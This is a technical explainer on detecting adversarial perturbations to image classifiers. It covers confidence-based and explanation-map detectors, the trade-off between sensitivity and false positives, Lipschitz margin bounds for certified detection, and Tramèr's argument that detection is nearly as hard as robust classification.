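# Detecting adversarial inputs from model confidence: sensitivity, false positives and the comparison with explanation maps

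## Attacks, confidence scores, explanation maps and the two kinds of detection error

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial input is a picture that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the classifier return the wrong label. One defence leaves the classifier as it is and adds a detector, a second procedure that examines each input and either flags it or lets it through. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence, meaning how strongly its output favours the chosen label. Others use explanation maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to that label.

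Either kind of detector can miss an attack or flag a harmless image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe what might follow a flag. A moderation service might send the image to a human reviewer, a face-recognition gate might ask for another proof of identity, and a self-driving car might make a safe stop. Each of these responses causes needless work or delay when there was no attack.

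### Attacks and their size

The usual formal definition, which Xu, Evans and Qi give in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), starts from an input x that a classifier g labels correctly. An attacker looks for a changed version x′ such that

g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here Δ is a distance between the two images, and ε is the attack size, the largest change the attacker makes. A clean input is one that nobody has attacked.

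The meaning of ε depends on which distance it refers to. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², which combines the changes across the whole image. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 is therefore smaller in ℓ2 distance than an ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by 8/255, even though 0.5 is the larger number.

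Three attacks come up often. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the classifier's loss J, a measure of how wrong the output is, and takes a single step, changing every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, so that x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the allowed distance ε of the original image and takes many smaller steps that increase the loss, moving the image back within that distance whenever it goes beyond it. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong class outscore the right one, and one of its settings lets the attacker choose by how much.

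These attacks differ a lot in strength at the same size. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) trained a network that labelled 89.11% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, FGSM cut that accuracy to 14.45% and PGD cut it to 0.78%. Quadrupling the size of the FGSM attack to 32/255 lowered accuracy only to 11.25%.

In their standard forms, all of these attacks target only the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it while also fooling the classifier.

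### Confidence scores

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, known as a logit. With zᵢ for the logit of class i, the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

People usually read pᵢ as the probability of class i, though nothing in the formula guarantees that a label with p = 0.9 is right nine times in ten. Three common scores follow from these numbers:

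- maximum softmax probability (MSP) = maxᵢ pᵢ
- margin = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, the highest logit minus the second-highest
- entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the MSP is 0.84, the margin between the top two logits is 2 and the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.52. If the logits shift to 3, 2.5 and 1, the label stays the same, but the MSP falls to 0.57, the margin to 0.5, and the entropy rises to 0.88. High confidence means a high MSP, a wide margin and low entropy. Some authors compute the margin from other output scores, such as the probabilities.

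The simplest detector flags an input when the model's confidence is low. *AEGIS* (2026) says early detectors of this type were based on the assumption that attacks reduce confidence, but objects that an adaptive attack can keep confidence high while still producing the wrong label. The assumption seems doubtful even for non-adaptive attacks. When Xu and colleagues tested FGSM, it often left the model with low confidence in the wrong label, but PGD can keep raising the loss after the label has changed, which may make the model very confident in the wrong class.

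Other detectors alter the input and measure how much the prediction changes. Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) runs the classifier on the original image and on a copy with fewer colour levels or smoothed pixels. It sums the absolute differences between the two softmax outputs, which gives a score between 0 and 2, and flags the image if the score is too high. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses six mild alterations, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Its score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how much the MSP changes.

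### Explanation maps

An explanation map assigns a number to every pixel or region of an input. The methods differ in what the number measures.

- A gradient map records how fast the chosen class's score would change if each pixel changed a little.
- Integrated Gradients averages such gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies each average by the pixel's distance from its reference value.
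- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory: a feature's score is its average effect on the prediction when it joins the other features, taken over all the orders in which they could join.
- Grad-CAM weights the internal feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradient and sums them, which gives a coarse heat map of the regions that mattered.

Detectors can use these maps only if attacks detectably change them, and there is reason to think they do. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanation maps can be highly sensitive to adversarial perturbations, and measures the effect by correlating each clean image's map with that of its attacked version. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of radiological images, the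 heat map for a chest X-ray stayed on the key regions when only random noise was added, but attacking the noisy image badly disrupted the map.

Detection in practice is harder than either comparison suggests, because the detector does not have the clean original. It has only one image and its map, so it must compare that map with what is normal for the predicted class, or with the map of the same image after a further disturbance.

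### Counting the errors

Most detectors of both kinds boil an input down to a suspicion score and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold. With MSP, for instance, the suspicion score can simply be 1 − MSP. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean inputs, and the detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial inputs | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
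| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. For example, a detector that flags 850 of 1,000 adversarial inputs has a sensitivity of 85%. Specificity is the share of clean inputs that it lets through, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share that it wrongly flags. The FPR always equals one minus specificity, so a specificity of 95% means an FPR of 5%. These illustrative figures are realistic, since feature squeezing caught 84.53% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 4.93%.

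Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more clean inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR (vertical axis) against FPR (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversarial input has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank attacks as less suspicious than clean inputs.

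AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that refuse half of all clean inputs, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still be weak at practical thresholds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 99.44% and caught 98.15% of successful attacks at an FPR of 3.98%. When Xu and colleagues raised the threshold to cut the FPR to 0.40%, it caught 78.75%. *VoteAlign* (2026) therefore measures detection at low FPRs, where a detector has to work if attacks are rare.

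### Attacks that fail

Some attacks leave the model's predicted label unchanged. Researchers disagree about how to treat these attacks, and the choice can alter the apparent effect of attack size.

Zhang and colleagues count only successful attacks when they compute TPR, and Aldahdooh and colleagues also test detectors on successful attacks. Xu and colleagues report successful and failed attacks separately. Their detectors flagged between 20% and 25% of failed attacks, depending on the dataset. They leave failed attacks out of the AUROC because it is unclear what the detector should output for them. Kalita and Singh compare clean images with attacked images and list the attack's success rate in a separate column, which is as low as 6% for one adaptive attack. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, count an attacked input as a true positive if the detector flags it or the final label is still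 correct.

Suppose a detector flags 85% of successful attacks and 20% of failed ones, whatever the attack size. If an attacker perturbs 100 images, 60 of the attacks succeed at a small attack size and 80 succeed at a larger one.

| What counts as a detection | 60 succeed | 80 succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, among successful attacks | 85% | 85% |
| Flagged, among all attacked images | 59% | 72% |
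| Flagged or still correctly labelled, among all attacked images | 91% | 88% |

The detector treats each group the same way in both columns. But the counting rule determines whether its sensitivity appears to stay flat, rise or fall as attack size increases.

Counting only successful attacks seems the best way to judge a detector, and it fits the definition of an adversarial input as one that the classifier gets wrong. The other rules are also useful. Flagging a failed attempt can expose an attacker who is still searching, as Xu and colleagues point out, and an operator may care mostly about whether the whole system gives a wrong answer. But results under different rules shouldn't appear on the same graph.

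### Three meanings of "a larger perturbation"

The phrase can refer to the attack size, which the attacker picks; the declared budget, which is the largest attack size the defender promises to catch; or probe noise, which is the disturbance the detector adds to an input to see how the prediction changes.

Zhang and colleagues use separate notation for the attacker's perturbation and the detector's. The attacker adds δ to a clean input x, giving x̂ = x + δ. The detector receives an input z, which may or may not be an attack, and adds its own perturbation σ to make a copy, z′ = z + σ. The defender chooses the budget ε and announces it in advance. In their detectors, ε limits how far σ can move the input and sets the detection threshold, so raising it changes the detector even if attackers change nothing.

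The change used to probe an input can be random or deliberate. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* uses random noise, which moves the prediction for a clean image in no particular direction. Zhang and colleagues follow the gradient to push the input towards a different label, much as an attacker would. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the image.

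### Why attack size alone leaves the false-positive rate unchanged

Write s(x) for the suspicion score and τ for the threshold. Then

FPR = P(s(x) > τ, given that x is clean)

Attack size appears nowhere in this expression. If the attacker doubles ε, the clean inputs keep the same pixels, because nobody attacked them. They get the same scores, and the same 50 out of 1,000 exceed the threshold. Only the top row of the confusion table can change. (With a random probe, the individual images that the detector flags may vary from run to run, but the expected rate stays put.)

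Aldahdooh and colleagues set one threshold for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 and tested it against white-box attacks, which have full access to the classifier, in 18 combinations of attack and size. The FPR was 5.07% in every case, but sensitivity ranged from 78.18% down to 0.20%. For PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, sensitivity fell from 8.20% to 0.20% as the attack size doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Li and Shoukry found the same pattern using their own counting rule. They counted 260 false positives among 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images at both 2/255 and 4/255, while true positives fell from 4,035 to 3,886.

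A false-positive rate that changes with attack size suggests that something else has changed too, often the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested LID, a detector that learns from examples of attacks how adversarial inputs sit relative to their neighbours. They retrained it for every attack, so each of its false-positive rates belongs to a different detector. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 24.71% in one PGD test and 0.26% in another. For PGD in the ℓ∞ norm, it fell from 1.81% at 8/255 to 0.26% at 16/255, presumably because larger changes were easier to separate from clean images.

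A threshold can change without retraining. If a researcher picks the threshold that gives the best accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked images, it depends on the attacks in that mixture. Xu and colleagues avoided this by setting the threshold from clean images alone, so that no more than 5% of them scored above it.

Their stronger probe also needed a higher threshold. On MNIST, smoothing over a 2 × 2 window needed a threshold of 0.0029 to meet the 5% limit, and smoothing over a 3 × 3 window needed 0.0390, because the heavier smoothing disturbed the clean digits more. Anyone who switched to the larger window and kept the old threshold would refuse more than 5% of clean images. A larger declared budget also tends to raise the FPR because of a bound on the margin.

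The scores of clean inputs can also change, regardless of the attack's strength. A new camera or a different mix of users may alter them, and even two samples from the same source differ somewhat. Xu and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of clean inputs, but it flagged 8.33% of the clean ImageNet photographs in the held-out half.

### Three meanings of "accuracy"

A claim that accuracy falls as perturbations grow may refer to the classifier, the detector or both together, and their accuracy figures can differ widely. One example is feature squeezing against PGD at 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues.

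The classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs is the share it still labels correctly, which here is 0.78%. This figure does not depend on the detector.

The detector's accuracy is the share of a mixed test set that it correctly classifies as clean or adversarial. In the confusion table above, it is (850 + 950)/2,000, or 90%. In the PGD example, the detector flagged 8.20% of successful attacks and 5.07% of clean images, so its accuracy on an equal mixture would be about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy depends heavily on the mixture. If one input in a hundred is adversarial, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

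The combined accuracy of the classifier and detector is the share of inputs that the whole system handles acceptably. An attacked input counts if the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly, which happens about 9% of the time in the PGD example. A clean input counts if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector lets it through. The classifier labeled 89.11% of clean images correctly and the detector flagged 5.07% of them, so the combined accuracy on clean images is between 84% and 89%, depending on how many of the flagged images the classifier had mislabeled.

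You can't always tell from a paper's label which of these a number is. Li and Shoukry report a detector accuracy of 0.88 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but this is the accuracy of the classifier and detector together. They use the standard formula of true positives plus true negatives over the total, but their true positives include attacked images that passed unflagged with the right label, and their false positives include clean images that passed unflagged with the wrong one.

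## What theory says: a larger declared budget means refusing more clean inputs

A defender who promises to catch larger attacks has to refuse more clean images. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof of this, which depends on how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes.

Treat the classifier f as a function that turns an image into a list of class scores. It is L-Lipschitz if, for any two images u and v,

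‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

L limits how far the scores can move for a given change in the image. If L = 1 and both distances are ℓ2 distances, an attacker who moves an image by 0.3 can move the list of scores by at most 0.3. The fall in the right class's score and the rise in the wrong class's score both count toward that limit.

### The margin bound

Suppose the classifier gives a clean image x the label y, and an attacker changes it by at most ε to get x̂, which the classifier labels j. Write a for the fall in the score of y and b for the rise in the score of j:

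a = f_y(x) − f_y(x̂) and b = f_j(x̂) − f_j(x)

Adding the two and regrouping the terms gives

a + b = [f_y(x) − f_j(x)] + [f_j(x̂) − f_y(x̂)]

The first bracket is the lead of y over j on the clean image. The margin q(x) is the lead of y over its closest rival, so the bracket is at least q(x). For the same reason, the second bracket is at least q(x̂). Therefore q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ a + b.

The speed limit caps the other side. For any two numbers, a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²). The square root of a² + b² is no larger than ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖, which also counts the changes in all the other classes, and that distance is at most Lε. Putting the pieces together:

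q(x̂) ≤ √2 · Lε − q(x)

Zhang and colleagues prove this for any ℓp norm, with a constant c = 2^((p−1)/p) in place of √2. For ℓ∞ the constant is 2.

An attack can change the margin by at most cLε, and it must remove the clean image's margin before building any on the other side of the boundary. With L = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the maximum change is 0.71. If an image has a clean margin of 0.5, the attacker can build a margin of at most 0.21 on the other side. If the clean margin is 0.8, no attack within the budget can succeed, because 0.8 exceeds the maximum change.

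The detector never sees x, so it can't subtract q(x). But a margin is never negative, so every successful attack within the budget has a margin of at most cLε. A detector that flags every input with a margin that small will catch all of these attacks, whatever method the attacker used and whether or not the attacker knew about the detector.

The price is that clean images can have small margins too:

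FPR(ε) = P(q(x) ≤ cLε, given that x is clean)

Here ε is the declared budget, and raising it raises the threshold. The detector still refuses every clean image it refused before, and usually refuses some others too. The distribution of clean margins determines how quickly the refusal rate rises.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose architecture guarantees L = 1. The last two columns below are for a different rule on the same network.

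| Declared budget ε | Threshold √2 · ε | FPR | Threshold 2ε | FPR of SortNet's own rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 10.5% | 0.20 | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 31.5% | 0.60 | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 58.5% | 1.00 | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 95.0% | 2.00 | 100.0% |

The first three columns amount to a survey of the network's clean margins. About a tenth lie below 0.14 and only a twentieth above 1.41, so a budget of 1.0 leaves almost nobody served. (The discussion in the same paper puts the certified detector's FPR at 35–41% for ε = 0.5, but those figures match the two approximate detectors in its results, which had rates of 35.3% and 40.7%.)

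The bound also implies that an attack larger than the declared budget may evade the detector, depending on the image's starting margin. Suppose the defender declares a budget of 0.3, which sets the threshold at 0.42, and the attack has size 0.5. If the image starts with a margin of 0.35, the attacker can reach at most 0.36, which is below the threshold, so the detector still catches the attack. If it starts with a margin of 0.1, the attacker may reach 0.61 and get through. Sensitivity is therefore guaranteed to be 100% up to the budget but can fall beyond it, while the FPR stays at 31.5% whatever the attack's size.

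### Does SortNet's higher rate come only from a different constant?

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents SortNet, a network built to be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and proves that no perturbation smaller than half an image's margin can change its label. A detector can use this guarantee by flagging any input whose guaranteed radius is below ε, meaning its margin is below 2ε.

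In any one norm, this rule is the same as Zhang and colleagues' rule, although they present their lower FPR as an improvement on it. An input with a guaranteed radius above ε has no differently labelled image within ε, so it can't be a successful attack of that size. For an ℓ2-Lipschitz network, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, so a radius below ε means a margin below √2 · Lε, which is the threshold derived above.

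So the constant must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Linear interpolation between the four points measured with the √2 rule puts about 15% of clean margins below 0.2, 48% below 0.6 and 74% below 1.0, whereas SortNet's rule refused 22%, 59% and 86%. And 59% of a set of images can't have margins below 0.6 if only 58.5% have margins below 0.71. That discrepancy is tiny, but it means that the two runs didn't just apply different thresholds to the same margins from the same images.

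The smaller constant has a bigger problem. SortNet limits the change in each score to the largest change in any pixel, which is the ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can put the whole change into one pixel. The leading score may then fall by ε while another rises by ε, which cuts the lead by 2ε.

A toy network shows that an attack can get past the threshold √2 · ε. The network takes a single number t and returns two scores, t and −t, which makes it a small but valid SortNet. A clean input at t = 0.001 belongs to the first class. An attack of size ε = 0.1 moves it to −0.099, where the second class leads by 0.198. That lead is above √2 · ε, which is 0.141, so the attack gets through. It is below 2ε, which is 0.2, so the larger threshold catches it.

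The smaller threshold is only safe if the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 for both its inputs and its outputs, and the ℓ∞ property that the SortNet design guarantees doesn't imply that. Zhang and colleagues caught every attack they tried at the smaller threshold, so the trained network may behave better than the worst case, but their experiment doesn't rule out attacks they didn't try. A defender who relies only on the guaranteed property needs the 2ε threshold and has to accept the higher FPRs in the last column.

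### Two detectors for ordinary networks

For an ordinary pretrained network, nobody has a useful value of L. The computable bounds are so loose that the threshold would exceed every margin, and the detector would refuse every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local value, L′, from each input as it arrives.

Their basic detector, D_Adv, works as follows on an input z:

1. It notes the predicted label and attacks the input itself, taking up to ten steps away from that label. It never moves further than ε from z, and it stops if the label changes. Call the resulting image z′.
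2. It measures the lead of the original label at both images. At z′ this lead, q(z′), is negative if another class has overtaken it.
3. It estimates L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (c · max(‖z − z′‖, ε)).
4. It flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ cL′ε.

These steps can be simplified. Since z′ is never further than ε from z, the maximum in step 3 is always ε, so cL′ε equals q(z) − q(z′) and the test in step 4 becomes q(z′) ≤ 0. D_Adv therefore flags an input exactly when its own attack changes the predicted label or ties it with another.

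If z is a successful attack within the budget, the clean original lies within ε of z and has a different label, so a label change always exists within the detector's search range. A clean image passes only if the search finds no label change. The detector's FPR is therefore the share of clean images whose label a ten-step attack of size ε could have changed, and a larger ε lets the search cover a larger area around each image.

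The second detector, D_lc, adds a step in the opposite direction. It takes ten gradient steps towards a larger margin and ends at an image z̃, which the authors call a local centroid. An attacked image tends to sit near the boundary and so has further to climb. The detector flags z if

‖z̃ − z‖ ≥ (q(z̃) + q(z′)) / (cL′) − ε

with L′ now estimated from z̃ and z′. By the triangle inequality, this condition always holds when z′ has a different label. Given the same z′, then, D_lc should flag everything that D_Adv flags and perhaps a little more.

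The sweeps below cover VGG16 and ResNet-50, both convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each cell lists the FPR of D_Adv first and that of D_lc second.

| Declared ℓ2 budget | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 15.3% / 15.6% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 | 29.5% / 29.9% | 9.0% / 9.4% | 2.8% / 3.6% |
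| 0.3 | 74.8% / 75.8% | 24.6% / 23.7% | 6.5% / 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% / 93.6% | 34.4% / 32.8% | 14.0% / 15.4% |
| 1.0 | 99.6% / 99.7% | 54.8% / 53.5% | 25.0% / 26.6% |

Sensitivity to an iterative gradient attack was 100% in every test on VGG16, at least 99.3% on ResNet-50 and at least 97% on ViT-B/16. The two detectors are almost interchangeable, as expected from the algebra. D_lc scores about a point lower in some of the ResNet-50 tests, which shouldn't happen with identical probes. Different random seeds may explain the gap.

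These budgets are small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 moves each value by less than half a step on the usual 255-step scale, but a detector guaranteed to catch it must refuse three in ten clean images. Zhang and colleagues regard 0.1 as about the practical limit for this network. In the ℓ∞ norm, D_lc caught every attack at 2/255 but refused 90.5% of clean images. Researchers commonly test attacks four times that size.

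The FPR of D_Adv depends as much on the classifier as on the budget ε. At ε = 0.5 it was 14.0% on ViT-B/16 and 92.7% on VGG16, though the datasets also differed. With LeNet-5 on MNIST, where the digits are easy to tell apart, it was 8% at ε = 0.5 and 47% at ε = 2.0. Replacing VGG16 with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 made little difference, with an FPR of 12.2% at ε = 0.05 and 90.5% at ε = 0.5.

The FPR of two other detectors in the same tests did not change with attack size. ContraNet uses a generator to reconstruct the image from the predicted class and flags the image if the reconstruction looks too different from it. On CIFAR-10 it refused 9.0% of clean images and caught between 74.6% and 87.8% of attacks. A²D measures how much perturbation it takes to change the prediction, on the theory that an attacked image needs less. On ViT-B/16 its FPR was 11.2%, and its sensitivity rose from 89.5% at attack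 size 0.1 to 93.1% at 1.0.

That is because neither detector sets its threshold from a declared budget. PASA, which combines the sensitivity of predictions and explanation maps to noise, also uses thresholds calibrated in advance. A²D is especially similar to D_Adv, since both probe the distance to another label. But D_Adv requires that distance to be at least the defender's declared budget ε, while A²D uses a fixed cut-off.

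Which approach looks better depends on the budget. On ViT-B/16 at a budget of 0.1, D_lc beat A²D on both detection and false positives, catching 100% of attacks with an FPR of 3.6%. At 1.0 it caught 99.3% but refused 26.6% of clean images, more than twice A²D's rate. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5, ContraNet missed 15% of attacks, a serious weakness, but D_lc refused 93.6% of clean images, too many for most services to use it.

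### What "certified" covers

Zhang and colleagues distinguish detection that a theorem guarantees for every attack within the budget from detection that they can certify only for particular attacked images. The full guarantee needs a valid L for the whole network. It then covers any change of size ε or less, in the stated norm, that changes the label, but not larger attacks or the classifier's ordinary mistakes on clean images. It also doesn't limit the FPR, since a detector that refuses every input would satisfy it.

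On ordinary networks the certificate is much weaker. For each attacked image, they compute the smallest constant that would satisfy the margin bound for that image and its clean original. For D_Adv this is

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (c‖x̂ − x‖)

If the detector's estimate L′ is at least L*, it provably flags this attack, and the detection counts as certified. D_lc has a similar condition that uses the local centroid. On VGG16, the two detectors met their conditions for 62–83% of successful attacks, depending on the budget. On ResNet-50, the range was 20–43% for D_Adv and 64–80% for D_lc.

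But L* depends on x, the clean original, which an operator facing a suspicious upload doesn't have, so nobody can check the condition in use. The condition also applies to one attacked image at a time, so meeting it for one attack on a photograph guarantees nothing about the next attack on the same photograph. The percentage helps explain why the detector worked in a test, but "80% certified" does not mean that a future attack has an 80% chance of being caught.

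A defender can increase the certified share by running several probes and keeping the largest L′. For D_Adv on VGG16 at ε = 0.1, this raised the share from 76.4% to 93.5% and the FPR by two points. Across all the tests, it added at most 7.3 points to the FPR and made detection roughly two to three times slower.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. It searches within the budget for the wrong answer with the widest possible margin, because the theoretical rule treats a wide margin as safe.

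On CIFAR-10 this made the attack more effective. At ε = 0.5 it fooled the classifier on 98.5% of images, compared with 78.5% for the ordinary attack, but both detectors caught every successful attack. On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, D_Adv caught 87.4% and D_lc caught 99.0%. No attack both fooled the classifier and escaped D_Adv on more than 2.8% of all images, or escaped D_lc on more than 0.9%.

The certified share fell much further, from 76.4% to 9.0% for D_Adv on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, although the detector still caught every adversarial input. Using several probes raised the certified share to 98.0%.

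These results are encouraging, but the attack seems to aim at the wrong target. As the algebra shows, D_Adv tests whether a ten-step search can find another label, which is only an indirect test of whether the margin is wide. A better attack would look for a wrong answer from which that search fails, for example because the gradients point in unhelpful directions. The clean original would still lie within ε, so a more thorough search could find it, but would take longer. Until someone tries such an attack, the low evasion rates apply only to attackers who maximise the margin.

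### Wider margins lower the price

If small clean margins cause the false alarms, training that widens those margins relative to L should produce fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained VGG16 on images attacked with PGD at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 (adversarial training), then ran the same detectors on the trained model.

Adversarial training reduced the FPR of D_lc from 93.6% to 32.2% at a declared budget of 0.5, with sensitivity at 99.6%, and from 29.9% to 7.6% at a budget of 0.1. Training on images with added Gaussian noise reduced it less, to 51.5% at a budget of 0.5. In both cases the FPR still rose with the budget. After adversarial training, it was 4.0% at a budget of 0.05, 20.0% at 0.3 and 32.2% at 0.5.

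So the steep rise on the standard VGG16 is partly due to that network. However, the improvement requires retraining the classifier, and one of the method's main attractions is that it works on a pretrained one without this step. Making the classifier harder to fool also solves part of the problem the detector was meant to solve.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

That dependence on the classifier extends beyond this detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to attacks of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to attacks of size ε/2.

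The argument concerns a system that either labels an image or refuses it. Tramèr counts the system as robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right label or refuses. Refusing x counts as a failure, so a system that refuses every image is not robust on any clean image.

Now build a classifier that never refuses. An attacker gives it an image x̂ that lies within ε/2 of x.

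- If the original system accepts x̂, output its label. Since x̂ is well within ε of x, that label is right.
- If the system refuses x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that label.

The search always finds an image, because x is in range and the system accepts x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system must have labelled it correctly, and the new classifier is therefore right. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

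The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a classifier is robust at ε/2, and a detector refuses any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If a wrongly labelled image x̂ at distance ε from x were accepted, the midpoint between them would have the same wrong label, because it is within ε/2 of x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust, which is a contradiction.

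The first direction works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The second also requires a point halfway between any two inputs, which always exists under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The proof doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch, its area, doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

#### Half the threshold, if refused images don't count

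The reverse construction closely resembles D_Adv but searches only half as far. This is enough because its guarantee is weaker. Zhang and colleagues want to catch every successful attack, including attacks on clean images that the detector would have refused anyway. Tramèr already counts those images as failures, so the guarantee doesn't need to cover attacks on them.

The same saving is available in the margin bound. Set the threshold at cLε/2. If the detector accepts a clean image, that image's margin is above cLε/2, so the bound leaves any attack on it with less than cLε/2, and the detector flags the attack. In the SortNet test, a budget of 1.0 would then need a threshold of 0.71 and refuse 58.5% of clean images rather than 95%. (This uses the constant √2, with the weakness described above.)

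Whether that is a good trade depends on the application, and it might be a bad one for a moderation service. A banned picture whose small margin would have sent it to a human reviewer could get through after a slight alteration, and the uploader chooses which picture to submit.

#### The gap in computing time

The title includes the word "nearly" because the constructed classifier is much less practical than the detector. It needs no more training data, but it would be too slow to use, because searching every image within ε/2 for one that a neural network accepts is an intractable optimisation problem.

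Good detectors could therefore in principle be easy to build while fast robust classifiers are not. Researchers have constructed artificial datasets on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions, and Tramèr's proof doesn't rule out a robust detector for them.

Tramèr doubts that computing time is the main limit on robustness for ordinary images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but fails to generalise to new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. At the time, Tramèr knew of no way to use extra computing time to improve robustness. As long as that holds, a claim to detect attacks of size ε deserves the same scepticism as a claim to classify correctly under attacks of size ε/2.

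More recent work leaves the question open. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model. The result relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. For classification, the paper proves that, given a roughly quadratic gap in resources, every learnable task has either an attack that works on all the weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all the weaker attackers. Neither result shows that slow inference would help on a dataset like CIFAR-10, but the paper cites experiments in which extra computation on each query made reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more robust.

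#### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the proof to check the published results of 14 detectors. The method subtracts a detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. The remainder is a lower bound on the robust accuracy that the detector's results imply. Tramèr compared this bound with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the attack size.

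Twelve of the 14 papers reported results that implied a classifier far better than any then available, but none of the 14 mentioned such a breakthrough. Feature squeezing's ImageNet results implied an accuracy of at least 67% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, when the best classifier achieved 54%. Another detector's results implied 75% on CIFAR-10 at a size of 1.45, when the best figure was 30%.

More likely, the detectors were not as good as reported. Most evaluations used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors. The check still works, although the exact gaps will have changed because the classifiers in this comparison date from 2021 or earlier.

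The VGG16 results easily pass this test. At ε = 0.5, D_lc refuses 93.6% of clean images, so it is robust in Tramèr's sense on at most 6.4% of them. A classifier with robust accuracy that low would be unremarkable. After adversarial training, the upper limit rises to about 68%, which applies to an implied classifier facing perturbations of size 0.25. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already reached 66% at size 0.85. A sensitivity of 100% is believable here because the detector refuses so many clean images.

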